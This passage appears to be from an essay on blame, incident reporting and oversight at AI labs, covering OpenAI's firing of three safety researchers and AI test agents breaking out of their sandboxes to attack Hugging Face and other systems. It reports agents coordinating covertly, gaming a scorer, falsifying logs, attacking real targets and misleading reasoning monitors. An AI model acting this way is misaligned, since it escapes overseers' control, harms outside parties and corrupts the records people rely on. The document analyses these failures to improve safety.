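Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. All three wanted to keep models *monitorable*, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch it misbehaving. Korbak and Balesni had also helped investigate how OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records for that investigation.

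On 1 September, The Information published an article about a technique behind Astra, OpenAI's new model, that reportedly made the model's reasoning harder to see, and OpenAI suspected a leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that the security team called three safety researchers into meetings that month, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, and reportedly found that they had set messages in those chats to disappear. OpenAI dismissed them on 1 October, and the Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals the same day.

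A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and each also posted an explanation on the social network X. The table combines the letter and the posts.

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Research on monitoring; METR's technical contact | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing |
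| Balesni | Alignment evaluations; talks with other companies about keeping models monitorable | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He removed sensitive details before sharing material, checked with his managers and never shared company secrets |
| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe | Accessing an executive's email | She opened one email by accident and reported it within minutes |

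In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny giving The Information its story and say the article hurt their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits to unmonitorable designs. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

In its first statement, OpenAI cited policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 9 October the company added that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three researchers had disclosed, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026). It told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once and that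 the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

Both sides accept that OpenAI dismissed all three and that its stated reasons concerned information rather than the quality of their work. OpenAI praised their contributions and their willingness to challenge ideas. In an internal memo that the company gave to NPR, a research leader also "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, which include clear rules for working with outside safety groups.

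OpenAI and the three employees it dismissed disagree about whether the three broke any policy and how clear the policies were. OpenAI calls the policies clear, but Korbak and colleagues write that the company was developing them during the Hugging Face investigation. Readers could check this if OpenAI published the rules on outside contact that applied in August, with the date it adopted each. The two sides also disagree about what OpenAI told Korbak. He says that the only reason he heard, at a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety, was how he communicated with METR, and that he received nothing in writing. In its comments to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the company did not link the dismissals to METR.

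OpenAI has not disclosed what information it thinks the three mishandled, who received it, or which of them broke which rule. It may have good reasons to keep some of this private, such as trade secrets, the privacy of former staff and a possible lawsuit. The phrase "beyond what they had disclosed" could matter a great deal, because the earlier discussion of theft suggested that immunity should require a full account, checked against the company's logs. Even a company with a just culture could dismiss the three if they admitted a little and hid the rest, but not if they answered every question and the company simply disapproved of the contacts. The use of disappearing messages does not settle which happened. A leaker would use them, but many people in the field also use them for ordinary conversation, and neither side can prove what was in the messages once they are gone.

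On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Later that month, the company's president signed a White House accord that included working with an outside evaluator or auditor. Two days after that, OpenAI dismissed METR's main technical contact. Koch and two co-authors, who support AI whistleblowers, point to this sequence in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) and see it as a company policing its safety staff instead of itself. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but the leak inquiry explains it just as well as a change of mind about evaluators would.

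Even a sincere leak inquiry can put outspoken staff at greater risk of punishment. The article that started this one was about monitorability, so investigators had an obvious reason to look first at people who had argued for it inside the company. Suppose two researchers have each broken the same minor rule, which carries a sanction of 100. The quiet one has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, and the outspoken one, whose phone the security team asks to see, has a 90 per cent chance. Their expected sanctions are 10 and 90, even though the company applies the same rule to both and punishes nobody for their opinions. Nobody has shown that OpenAI chose whom to investigate in this way. It could reduce the suspicion that it did by having someone outside the security team approve each search and record the grounds for it.

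### The email Wang reported

Wang's case is the closest of the three to that of the engineer with the open connection. By her account, OpenAI gave her access to an executive's inbox so that she could help with recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked IT to remove it, but IT did not, and she could not remove it herself. The executive's emails appeared among her own with nothing to show whose they were, and she clicked on a sensitive one by mistake. She told the executive within minutes, and she asked IT again to remove the access.

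On those facts, opening the email was what Marx calls human error, and OpenAI was responsible for fixing the conditions that caused it. Her report gave the company the chance to check which other employees still had access to inboxes they no longer needed, and to change the display so that people could tell the emails apart. Like the template that leaves connections open by default, this kind of fault has probably affected more than one person.

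If OpenAI dismissed Wang for opening that email, it punished a prompt self-report. The company might not have noticed without her report, although a server log or a message marked as read could have revealed what happened. Wang says OpenAI told her that opening the email was the reason for her dismissal, and the word "accessing" in the company's first statement fits her case better than the other two. But OpenAI also says that the three broke policies more than once. It may have had other grounds for dismissing her, and the email may have played little or no part in the decision. The account of the incident comes from Wang and her co-authors, and neither the executive nor the IT department has publicly confirmed or denied it.

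Wang's former colleagues could be deterred from reporting their own mistakes even if they think OpenAI probably did not dismiss her over the email. Suppose an engineer has made a similar mistake and the figures from the second section apply: a sanction of 100, a 10 per cent chance of discovery without a report, and a mild preference for reporting, worth 5. The engineer thinks there is a one in five chance that OpenAI did dismiss Wang over the email and would punish any other self-report just as fully. The expected share of the sanction that a person who confesses still bears, *k*, is then 0.2. The left side of the inequality comes to −5, so the engineer keeps quiet. With the other figures unchanged, the engineer would keep quiet at any suspicion above 15 per cent.

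OpenAI may have acted properly and still have frightened people. Repeating that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns will not help much, because Wang's colleagues are wondering what happens to someone who admits a mistake. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns has no clause on this. The company could answer without revealing a secret by stating, with Wang's consent, whether the email she reported was among its grounds for disciplining her. It could also promise that nobody will face discipline for opening something by accident and reporting it the same day. That promise would carry little risk, since a spy gains nothing from reporting an email to the person it was meant for.

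Punishment is also a worse deterrent when the company is vague about the reason for it. Other staff can avoid the punished act if the company names it. But if the company says only that three people broke its trust, careful employees will avoid anything that resembles what they have heard, including contact with evaluators they are supposed to work with. The vague statement does little to deter someone who intends to steal model designs, because that person already knows it is forbidden.

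### Twenty members of Congress

On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the firings and the company's security incidents. Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, reports that the letter contained 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. The members asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

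Neither a reply from OpenAI nor a lawsuit by the three appears to have become public by early December 2026, though either could exist. OpenAI had answered an earlier letter in August from Rep. Greg Casar, whose office (2026) called the answer insufficient. Companies do not have to answer letters from individual members of Congress. A lawsuit would probably reveal more, because each side could demand the other's documents.

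The members assumed part of what is in dispute when they called the three "apparent whistleblowers", and the label may not fit the researchers' own case. Korbak says he was doing assigned work with an evaluator his employer had invited, and he does not claim to have exposed wrongdoing. A rule that protects only people who report a danger could leave out someone in his position, who needs to know what he may share and with whom.

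The House letter also repeats a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the report is correct, the employees were not too afraid to speak, but the company still failed to act. Colleagues who hear about this learn that a warning may achieve nothing, which would discourage them from speaking up even at a company that had never dismissed anyone.

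### How would anyone know if staff had gone quiet?

Korbak and colleagues write that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI communicated about them, have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They knew the company well and may have heard this from people who still work there, but they are also parties to the dispute and had left OpenAI when they wrote. Their claim is plausible, given what nurses said after the Vaught verdict, but like those nurses, they are judging how others will behave. Forlini provides a little evidence against the claim by describing continuing controversy among OpenAI's staff, but arguing about a colleague's dismissal is much safer than admitting one's own mistake.

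Resignations would be weak evidence that discipline silences staff. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several people who had left before the dismissals, including the head of safety systems, the head of ethics, a former leader of AI safety teams, and Achiam. It also mentions a messy reorganisation of the alignment teams. More departures this winter could be part of the same trend as these earlier ones.

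A fall in safety reports would also be ambiguous. According to the House letter, OpenAI has paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Fewer tests mean fewer near misses to report, even if nobody is afraid to report them. The Hugging Face breach probably increased reporting, because staff who have just read about an escaped model are more likely to notice a strange transcript. Either change could hide the effect of the dismissals.

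OpenAI could avoid this problem by having people read randomly chosen test logs, as the second section suggested, and comparing the share of near misses that staff reported before and after 1 October. Suppose the readers find 40 near misses from each period, and staff had reported 16 of the earlier ones but only 8 of the later ones. The rate has halved, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. With 100 from each period and the same rates, it would do so about one time in 500. The company would therefore need to read many logs, though AI systems could screen them first. The old logs should still exist, so OpenAI could start now and get a baseline from before the dismissals.

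The logs also record when each event happened, so the company could see whether people were taking longer to report it. Delays might appear before people stop reporting, as they wait to see whether anyone else will notice.

Comparing groups of staff would help show whether the dismissals caused a fall in reporting. Staff who deal with outside evaluators have the most reason to see themselves in Korbak's position, and engineers who maintain data centres have much less. If reporting fell sharply in the first group and hardly at all in the second, fear would be a likely explanation. If it fell equally in both, the reorganisation or the pause would be a better explanation. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic or Google DeepMind would be less informative, because staff at those companies read the same news and may also have grown cautious.

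An anonymous survey could include direct questions about fear, and would reach staff who have had nothing to report. It would be most useful if staff had answered the same questions before the dismissals. An outside body should run it, because staff would have to trust that nobody could trace their answers, which is harder at a company that has just asked employees to unlock their phones. The most frightened people may not reply, so a falling response rate in the safety teams would be a warning sign.

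If discipline makes staff more guarded, some of the effect would be on their conversations with outsiders, which internal logs don't record well. METR and similar groups would notice if their contacts began answering only the question asked or bringing a lawyer. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals, and any evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason to be discreet. Evaluators could routinely state in every evaluation how many employees they spoke to, whether managers were present, and whether anyone volunteered a problem, since routine figures are easier to publish than an accusation.

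Public letters offer a rougher measure. In July 2026, before the dismissals, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a call to slow down the most advanced AI development. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. Two years earlier, only four people then working at OpenAI had signed the "Right to Warn" letter. The letters were about different subjects, and asking for a slowdown was less risky than it sounds, since Altman called for one in September. Still, hundreds of people at OpenAI seem to have been willing to take a public position on safety last summer. If a similar letter this winter attracted only a few dozen signatures, all anonymous, the researchers' claim would look much stronger.

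None of the AI laws described in the previous section gives a regulator the task of stepping in when staff are afraid to speak up, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did at Watts Bar. For now, OpenAI would have to commission the study itself and publish the result even if it supported the researchers' claims.

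## How did recent AI failures come to light?

The ten failures in the table happened at five companies between February 2025 and July 2026. None clearly involves an employee who saw a problem and hid it. Accounts of recent failures should include such employees if fear of punishment were the main reason AI companies miss their own failures, although an employee who stayed silent would leave few traces.

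| Failure | First signal, and who noticed it | How long until someone acted | Who disclosed it first | Did the company blame an individual? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February 2025: Grok's instructions told it to ignore some criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump | Users, who asked Grok for its instructions | xAI removed the line soon after users posted it | Users | Yes, an unnamed employee |
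| OpenAI, April 2025: an update made GPT-4o flatter its users | Expert testers, before the release | OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later | Users | No |
| xAI, May 2025: Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations | Users | xAI explained the next day | Users | Yes, for an "unauthorized modification", but without a name |
| OpenAI, July 2026: models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face | Staff, who saw agents reach the internet against the rules around 26 May | 40 days until OpenAI took a compromised server offline, 54 until it began stopping the tests | Hugging Face | No |
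| Anthropic, from April 2026: three break-ins during tests | Staff searching old records in July | About three months after the earliest | Anthropic | No |
| Anthropic, January 2026: a fourth break-in | Staff gathering records for METR in August | About seven months | Anthropic | No |
| Meta and Google, 2026: one case each of break-ins during tests | Neither company knew at the time | Unclear | The companies | Unclear |

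### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into some of the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* describes this as the most serious documented loss of control over an AI system so far. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure how well they could hack. The models ran as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment that OpenAI had meant to cut off from the internet.

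Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them from one another. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have mainly been trying to find out how the test would be scored, because many had an impossible task and were looking for a way to cheat.

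OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this pattern more than six weeks before the break-in. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI wrote that around 26 May an internal team observed an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. In its account of May, OpenAI does not explain whom the team told or what anyone did about it.

The next signal came on 27 June, when a security monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test, which were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. The alert worked and responders correctly identified its cause, but staff made a mistake in letting the test continue.

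Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded and crashed the server that supplied them with software. This time responders found that somebody or something had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' passwords and closed the gaps they had found. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

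OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at that point, or understand why the agents' communication mattered. But their on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier. Each signal could have passed for an ordinary fault. Cheating on tasks is a familiar problem in training, security teams routinely handle network alerts, and servers crash. Someone who had seen all three signals might have realised that the agents were cooperating to get out. OpenAI conceded that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety and security incidents.

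All three of OpenAI's alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came at weekends. Agents keep running at weekends, when many of the people best able to interpret their behaviour are probably off work.

Hugging Face found the attack before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in, but did not know which model powered them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data.

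On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's responders to agents that had broken into more of OpenAI's infrastructure. The responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. They found passwords for Hugging Face among the files the agents had left behind, and on 20 July they asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because the attacker had used them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned from this exchange that its models were responsible for the attack. OpenAI (2026) told the public the following day.

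OpenAI therefore learned of the break-in a week after it ended, and partly by luck. If the responders had not found the passwords, or had deleted them without contacting anyone, the two companies might have kept investigating the same attack separately.

### "As quickly as possible"

Some employees had worried about OpenAI's tests long before any of these alerts. New York Times reporters saw the emails behind the warning mentioned in the previous section, and the paper's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes them. The two employees thought OpenAI's monitoring was too weak to judge how advanced its newest models were or to keep them secure. The executives wanted the tests to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees told the paper that no new security measures followed. Marcus (2026) reprinted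 the passage containing that claim in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

These two employees needed someone who could overrule the release schedule. A promise of immunity would not have helped them, because they were not confessing to anything and were willing to complain in writing. The answer they got was similar to the one in the hypothetical case of the evaluation team, where the executive refused to allow two more days.

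The emails may have seemed less prophetic at the time than they do now. They were about monitoring in general and came months before the breach, and there is no sign that they mentioned agents passing messages. A large company gets many warnings, and newspapers mostly write about the ones that come true. Even so, the executives reportedly did not dispute that monitoring was poor, but replied with a reason for not waiting.

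Independent researchers had a similar experience. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the same article, they found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages, the company's code and ChatGPT users' conversations. They said that OpenAI brushed them off at first. OpenAI could not fire these researchers, so fear of losing a job cannot explain why their warnings had so little effect.

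The public learned of the emails only because the employees spoke to reporters. OpenAI's August reply to Representative Greg Casar did not mention the warnings, according to the House letter that Constantin describes.

### What better monitors would have caught

After the breach, OpenAI expanded its use of monitors that read a model's written reasoning along with its actions. In August it estimated that these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. In late October, Constantin reports, OpenAI announced that the new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it ran them on the old records. This is good evidence that the two employees were right to ask for better monitoring of tests.

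Thirty hours is still a short warning compared with the two that OpenAI already had. In May, the team saw agents on the internet 46 days before the first intrusion into Hugging Face, and on-call staff investigated the network alert 14 days before the intrusion. The new monitors might have flagged those events too if they had been running. But the problem in June was that staff looked at an accurate alarm and let the test continue.

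OpenAI has changed the rule for that decision. The most serious alerts now summon staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the responders in June would probably have had to stop the test, because they had confirmed that the agents were communicating. The rule also makes it easier to be cautious, because anyone who looks foolish for halting an expensive test for nothing, especially at a company whose executives want tests to move fast, can now answer that they followed the procedure. Nobody has published why the on-call staff didn't stop the test, so fear of looking foolish may not have been their reason.

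The replay was also an easier test than real use, because OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like. A monitor can catch any known attack if it is sensitive enough, so the number of false alarms matters just as much. OpenAI's tests that week launched tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand, 20,000 agents would produce 20 false alarms. At one in a hundred, they would produce 200, and tired reviewers might start dismissing them, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did with warnings about faulty training environments.

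What a model writes can also mislead monitors. Anthropic tested its own new monitors on three of its incidents and found that those designed to block dangerous actions in real time caught the behaviour reliably. Another set, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the most worrying case because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was happening.

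### What OpenAI's investigators could examine

OpenAI let outsiders into the investigation early, which few companies have done. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist, all unpaid, spent a total of six days at its offices and received more than a thousand complete transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they could say whether it had removed anything important. Wijk and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important, apart from the cases they marked.

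Their work focused on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. It did not cover the earlier incidents in training or how OpenAI ran its own investigation. Outsiders therefore know a good deal about how 1,200 agents divided up their work, but very little about how the team that saw the earlier incidents in May interpreted them.

OpenAI's own report does little to fill that gap because it contains almost none of the employees' reasoning, as Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. OpenAI protected its on-call staff by not naming them, but it also left out why they thought the test could continue, which a blameless postmortem would explain. Without that explanation, responders at another company could make the same decision for the same reason.

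The timeline at the end of the report has a similar gap. It lists dozens of technical events, many to the minute, but omits the team's observation in May and the alert of 27 June, which appear only in the main text. OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, and that with hindsight some early signals could have led it to act sooner. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, two of the people best placed to contribute to that review, were among those OpenAI dismissed in October.

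AI developers can read their own logs, but these logs were not entirely trustworthy. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts, typically to make it seem that they had run a different command. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than human readers, and did not seem to be trying to hide their reasoning. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it saw had affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two accounts are hard to reconcile completely. A company that relies on old records to find its failures should keep a copy that the models cannot reach.

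### Anthropic found its incidents by looking

Anthropic's three break-ins came to light because OpenAI had disclosed its own. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began searching its records. By the next day it had found all three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April and had gone undetected for three months, mostly because nobody had thought to look.

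The test transcripts had already contained warning signs. In all four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the company it was attacking was real, but continued the attack. In another test, an unreleased model identified its target as real and stopped. Any of these transcripts would have given a reader strong reason to check the network connection, but they stayed in storage.

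Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. PyPI's automatic defences detected and removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 systems had installed and run it. The removal limited the damage but did not lead anyone to trace the package to Anthropic, and no victim had complained to the company.

The first search also missed an incident because it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these tests in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. METR's review therefore helped uncover an incident before METR had read anything, because Anthropic had to work out what to hand over.

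Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding all the known cases again is reassuring, but a developer that uses its own model to check its models' transcripts should also have people read a random sample.

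Anthropic's attitude to blame seems to have had little effect on how soon it found these incidents. Anthropic believes that neither it nor Irregular, a testing partner that built the environments, knew the open connections existed. If so, no one at either company could have reported them. Anthropic did take a blameless approach to the fixes, acting as if it alone were responsible even though Irregular had built the environments, and this may encourage staff to report the next open connection.

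METR may be able to check that belief. Its agreement with Anthropic, which runs for an initial eight weeks, allows employees to share confidential information with METR. This removes the uncertainty that Korbak described at OpenAI and lets METR ask whether any employee had noticed the connections earlier and said nothing.

Outsiders found another case. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic explained that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The table omits this case because it did not happen in a developer's own testing.

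Meta and Google have disclosed similar failures. In both cases, models left their test environments and attacked outside systems without the company's knowledge, according to 凤凰网. CNN reported Meta's case in August in "An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing", and The Indian Express reported Google's in September in "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI". Both reports came after Anthropic had urged other developers to search their records, which suggests that one company's disclosure may prompt others to look, as OpenAI's did at Anthropic.

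A company may protect employees who report failures internally and still not tell anyone outside. Koch and two co-authors list further OpenAI incidents, involving a German-language wiki, an Australian health insurance site and US government websites. They write that OpenAI kept at least one of these quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. The three were arguing against self-regulation, but Altman has conceded that the company was slower to disclose incidents than it would have liked. NPR reported that by October OpenAI was reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying the organisations the agents had affected.

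### A tester's unease and an employee's mistake

OpenAI had overruled a warning before. In April 2025, it prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the update, so OpenAI released it on 25 April. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Users complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

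In a review the following week, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had released the update because it did well in every measured test, even though a few testers had a bad feeling about it. OpenAI called this decision "the wrong call". It also admitted that none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery, and promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when test results were good.

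This review is, in one respect, a better postmortem than the much longer report on Hugging Face. Without blaming any individual, OpenAI described the decision, the evidence on each side and why the decision-makers went ahead. Other companies can learn from it to take a tester's vague unease seriously when no test measures what is bothering them. An equivalent account of 27 June would explain what the on-call staff thought the agents were doing.

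xAI reacted differently when users discovered in February 2025 that its chatbot, Grok, had been instructed to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, wrote on X that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He added that this person had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

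Three months later, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had bypassed its review process and changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation. Blaming an employee in February had not prevented another unapproved change in May. This time xAI also announced measures that did not depend on trusting individual employees. It would publish Grok's instructions, prevent staff from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

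Babuschkin's explanation may have been accurate, and he did not name the employee. But colleagues could presumably work out who had recently joined from OpenAI, so anyone at xAI who later regretted their own edit had reason to undo it without reporting it.

### Nobody noticed, nobody spoke or nobody listened

In six of the ten cases, Anthropic's four incidents and those at Meta and Google, nobody inside the company seems to have noticed at the time what the models were doing. To find these failures, the companies needed to check their test environments, monitor the tests and search old records. Promising not to punish people who report would not have revealed the failures directly, because nobody had anything to report.

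In two cases, both at OpenAI, the company went ahead despite warnings. Testers doubted the GPT-4o update, and before the Hugging Face breach, two employees complained about how tests were monitored. The breach was also partly an unnoticed failure, since OpenAI did not discover its models' activity inside Hugging Face until a week after they had finished. To act on such warnings, a company needs someone with the authority to delay a release or stop a test, and a rule for when that person must do so.

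None of the ten cases clearly involves an employee who noticed a failure and kept quiet for fear of punishment, which is the only one of these problems that blameless reporting directly solves. Blameless reporting could help with the others, but only if somebody acted on the reports. For example, a company could use reports of small oddities to decide what its monitors should look for.

The two Grok cases are hard to classify because xAI has not said whether any colleagues noticed the changes before users did. Whoever made the change in May must have known that they had avoided the review, so in a sense they kept quiet. If they avoided it on purpose, though, few reporting schemes would have offered them immunity. The Hugging Face breach could also involve silence. If the team that saw the agents in May told nobody else, somebody should find out whether they thought it unimportant or worried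 about how a report would be received.

The absence of known cases in which an employee hid a problem is weaker evidence than it looks, because such cases are the least likely to become public. An employee whose warning was ignored has emails to show a reporter, and a search of the records can reveal a failure that nobody noticed. An employee who hid a problem has reason to keep hiding it and may have deleted the evidence.

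If silence was involved in a third of all failures at AI companies, but those failures were only a quarter as likely as the rest to become public, they would make up one in nine public cases. There would then be about a 39 per cent chance that none of the eight cases that can be classified involved silence. The real uncertainty is greater, because four incidents came from the same company, Anthropic, and the same kind of test, and should not count as independent cases.

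Someone may also have noticed some of the six failures counted as unnoticed and not reported them. If an engineer had noticed one of Anthropic's open connections in May and said nothing, the July search would still have found the break-in, and the company would still have concluded that nobody knew. Six is therefore the maximum number of unnoticed cases.

When a company investigates a failure, it could ask everyone who worked on the test when they first saw anything odd, and promise not to discipline them for not mentioning it. An outside body such as METR could collect the answers and give the company only the dates.

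## Which violations should still be punished, and who decides?

A company that promises not to discipline people for what they report also has to say which violations it will still punish. Nearly everyone would punish stealing a model, and few would punish an engineer who admits a mistake the same afternoon. It is harder to decide whether to punish someone who kept quiet about a mistake for a month, or who skipped a check because a manager was in a hurry.

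### Would a colleague have done the same?

The best-known way to decide is the *substitution test*, which Johnston, an airline training captain, proposed in 1995. The people judging an unsafe act imagine an equally competent and motivated person in the same position. If that person could well have made the same mistake, the one who made it is probably blameless, and punishing them will not stop the next person from making it. In the version Vietnam Airlines publishes, the peers of the person who made the mistake make this judgement.

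James Reason built the test into a decision tree that many organisations have since adapted, including Finland's transport agency in Traficom's *Decision making chart*. The questions run roughly as follows:

1. Did the person intend the harm as well as the act? If so, it was sabotage.
2. Had they taken a prohibited substance, other than for a medical reason?
3. Did they knowingly break a procedure? If the procedure was available, workable and easy to understand, they may have been reckless. If not, the organisation shares the responsibility.
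4. Would an equally qualified colleague have done the same? If not, poor training or selection may explain the mistake. If neither does, the person may have been negligent.
5. Have they done something similar before? Vietnam Airlines adds that earlier mistakes do not presume guilt, but may show that the person needs training.

The third question matters because breaking a rule is, by itself, weak evidence of fault. Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, describes three technicians who each miss the same crack in an aircraft's fuselage (two of the examples come from David Marx). The first uses a work stand and bright lights, as the airline requires. The second walks underneath with a torch to save effort. The third does the same, but only because the stand is broken, there are no strong lights, the shift is short-staffed and the aircraft is about to leave. Although the second and third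 technicians break the same rule, Reason blames the second and holds the airline ultimately responsible for the third's violation.

Later versions of the tree place more emphasis on the organisation. Network Rail's *A Guide to using the Fair Culture Flowchart* (2013), from the company that runs Britain's tracks, recommends actions for the person's manager as well as for the person. In English hospitals, NHS England's *Being fair tool* starts with the substitution test and covers intent later. Staff may use it only after a wider inquiry into the incident has raised concerns about an individual. A member of the patient-safety team and a member of the workforce team must use it together.

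### Dekker's objection

Sidney Dekker (2008), in *Just culture*, argued that organisations worry too much about where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and too little about who draws it. In his view, negligence is a judgement somebody makes after the act rather than a fact investigators can find in it, and others could reasonably describe the same act differently.

One of Dekker's examples is a British surgeon who moved to New Zealand, where three patients died during or just after operations. Prosecutors charged the surgeon with manslaughter. But the deaths could also be signs of problems that punishing the surgeon doesn't fix, such as poor checks on surgeons' skills or a hospital that assigned medical students instead of junior doctors to assist the surgeon.

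Dekker thought the questions in the tree only lead to more judgements. People knowingly adapt procedures all the time, because written instructions never quite fit the work, and inspectors can disagree about whether training was "deficient" or standard for the industry. The Global Aviation Information Network's guide defines negligence using words such as "reasonable" and "prudent", which somebody has to interpret. A European directive forbade states from prosecuting people for incidents they had reported, except in cases of gross negligence, but let those states' courts decide what counted as gross.

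AI companies leave the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's promise to respond to confirmed breaches of its safety framework with "appropriate and proportional corrective action". An engineer cannot tell from this who decides what is proportional.

Dekker is right that no flowchart can replace judgement, but the questions are still useful. A manager who has to decide whether a colleague would have done the same must ask some colleagues, which a manager who only feels let down would not do. Dekker accepted that such judgements are possible but objected to guidance that treats them as facts about the act.

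There is little evidence that who judges a violation affects reporting. Dekker cites an article in a controllers' magazine that says incident reports fell by half after air traffic controllers were prosecuted over a near miss. That supports keeping prosecutors away from honest mistakes, but it is not evidence about whom an employer should choose instead.

Dekker described how the alternatives can go wrong. Some countries place a prosecutor inside the aviation regulator so that the prosecutor understands the work. But a regulator whose own poor oversight contributed to an incident may find it convenient to blame a pilot. A professional body may likewise sacrifice one member to keep outsiders from interfering. The same conflict of interest arises in an AI company when a security team judges a breach of a rule it wrote badly, or when a manager judges someone for rushing to meet a deadline the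 manager set.

### What happened at Mersey Care

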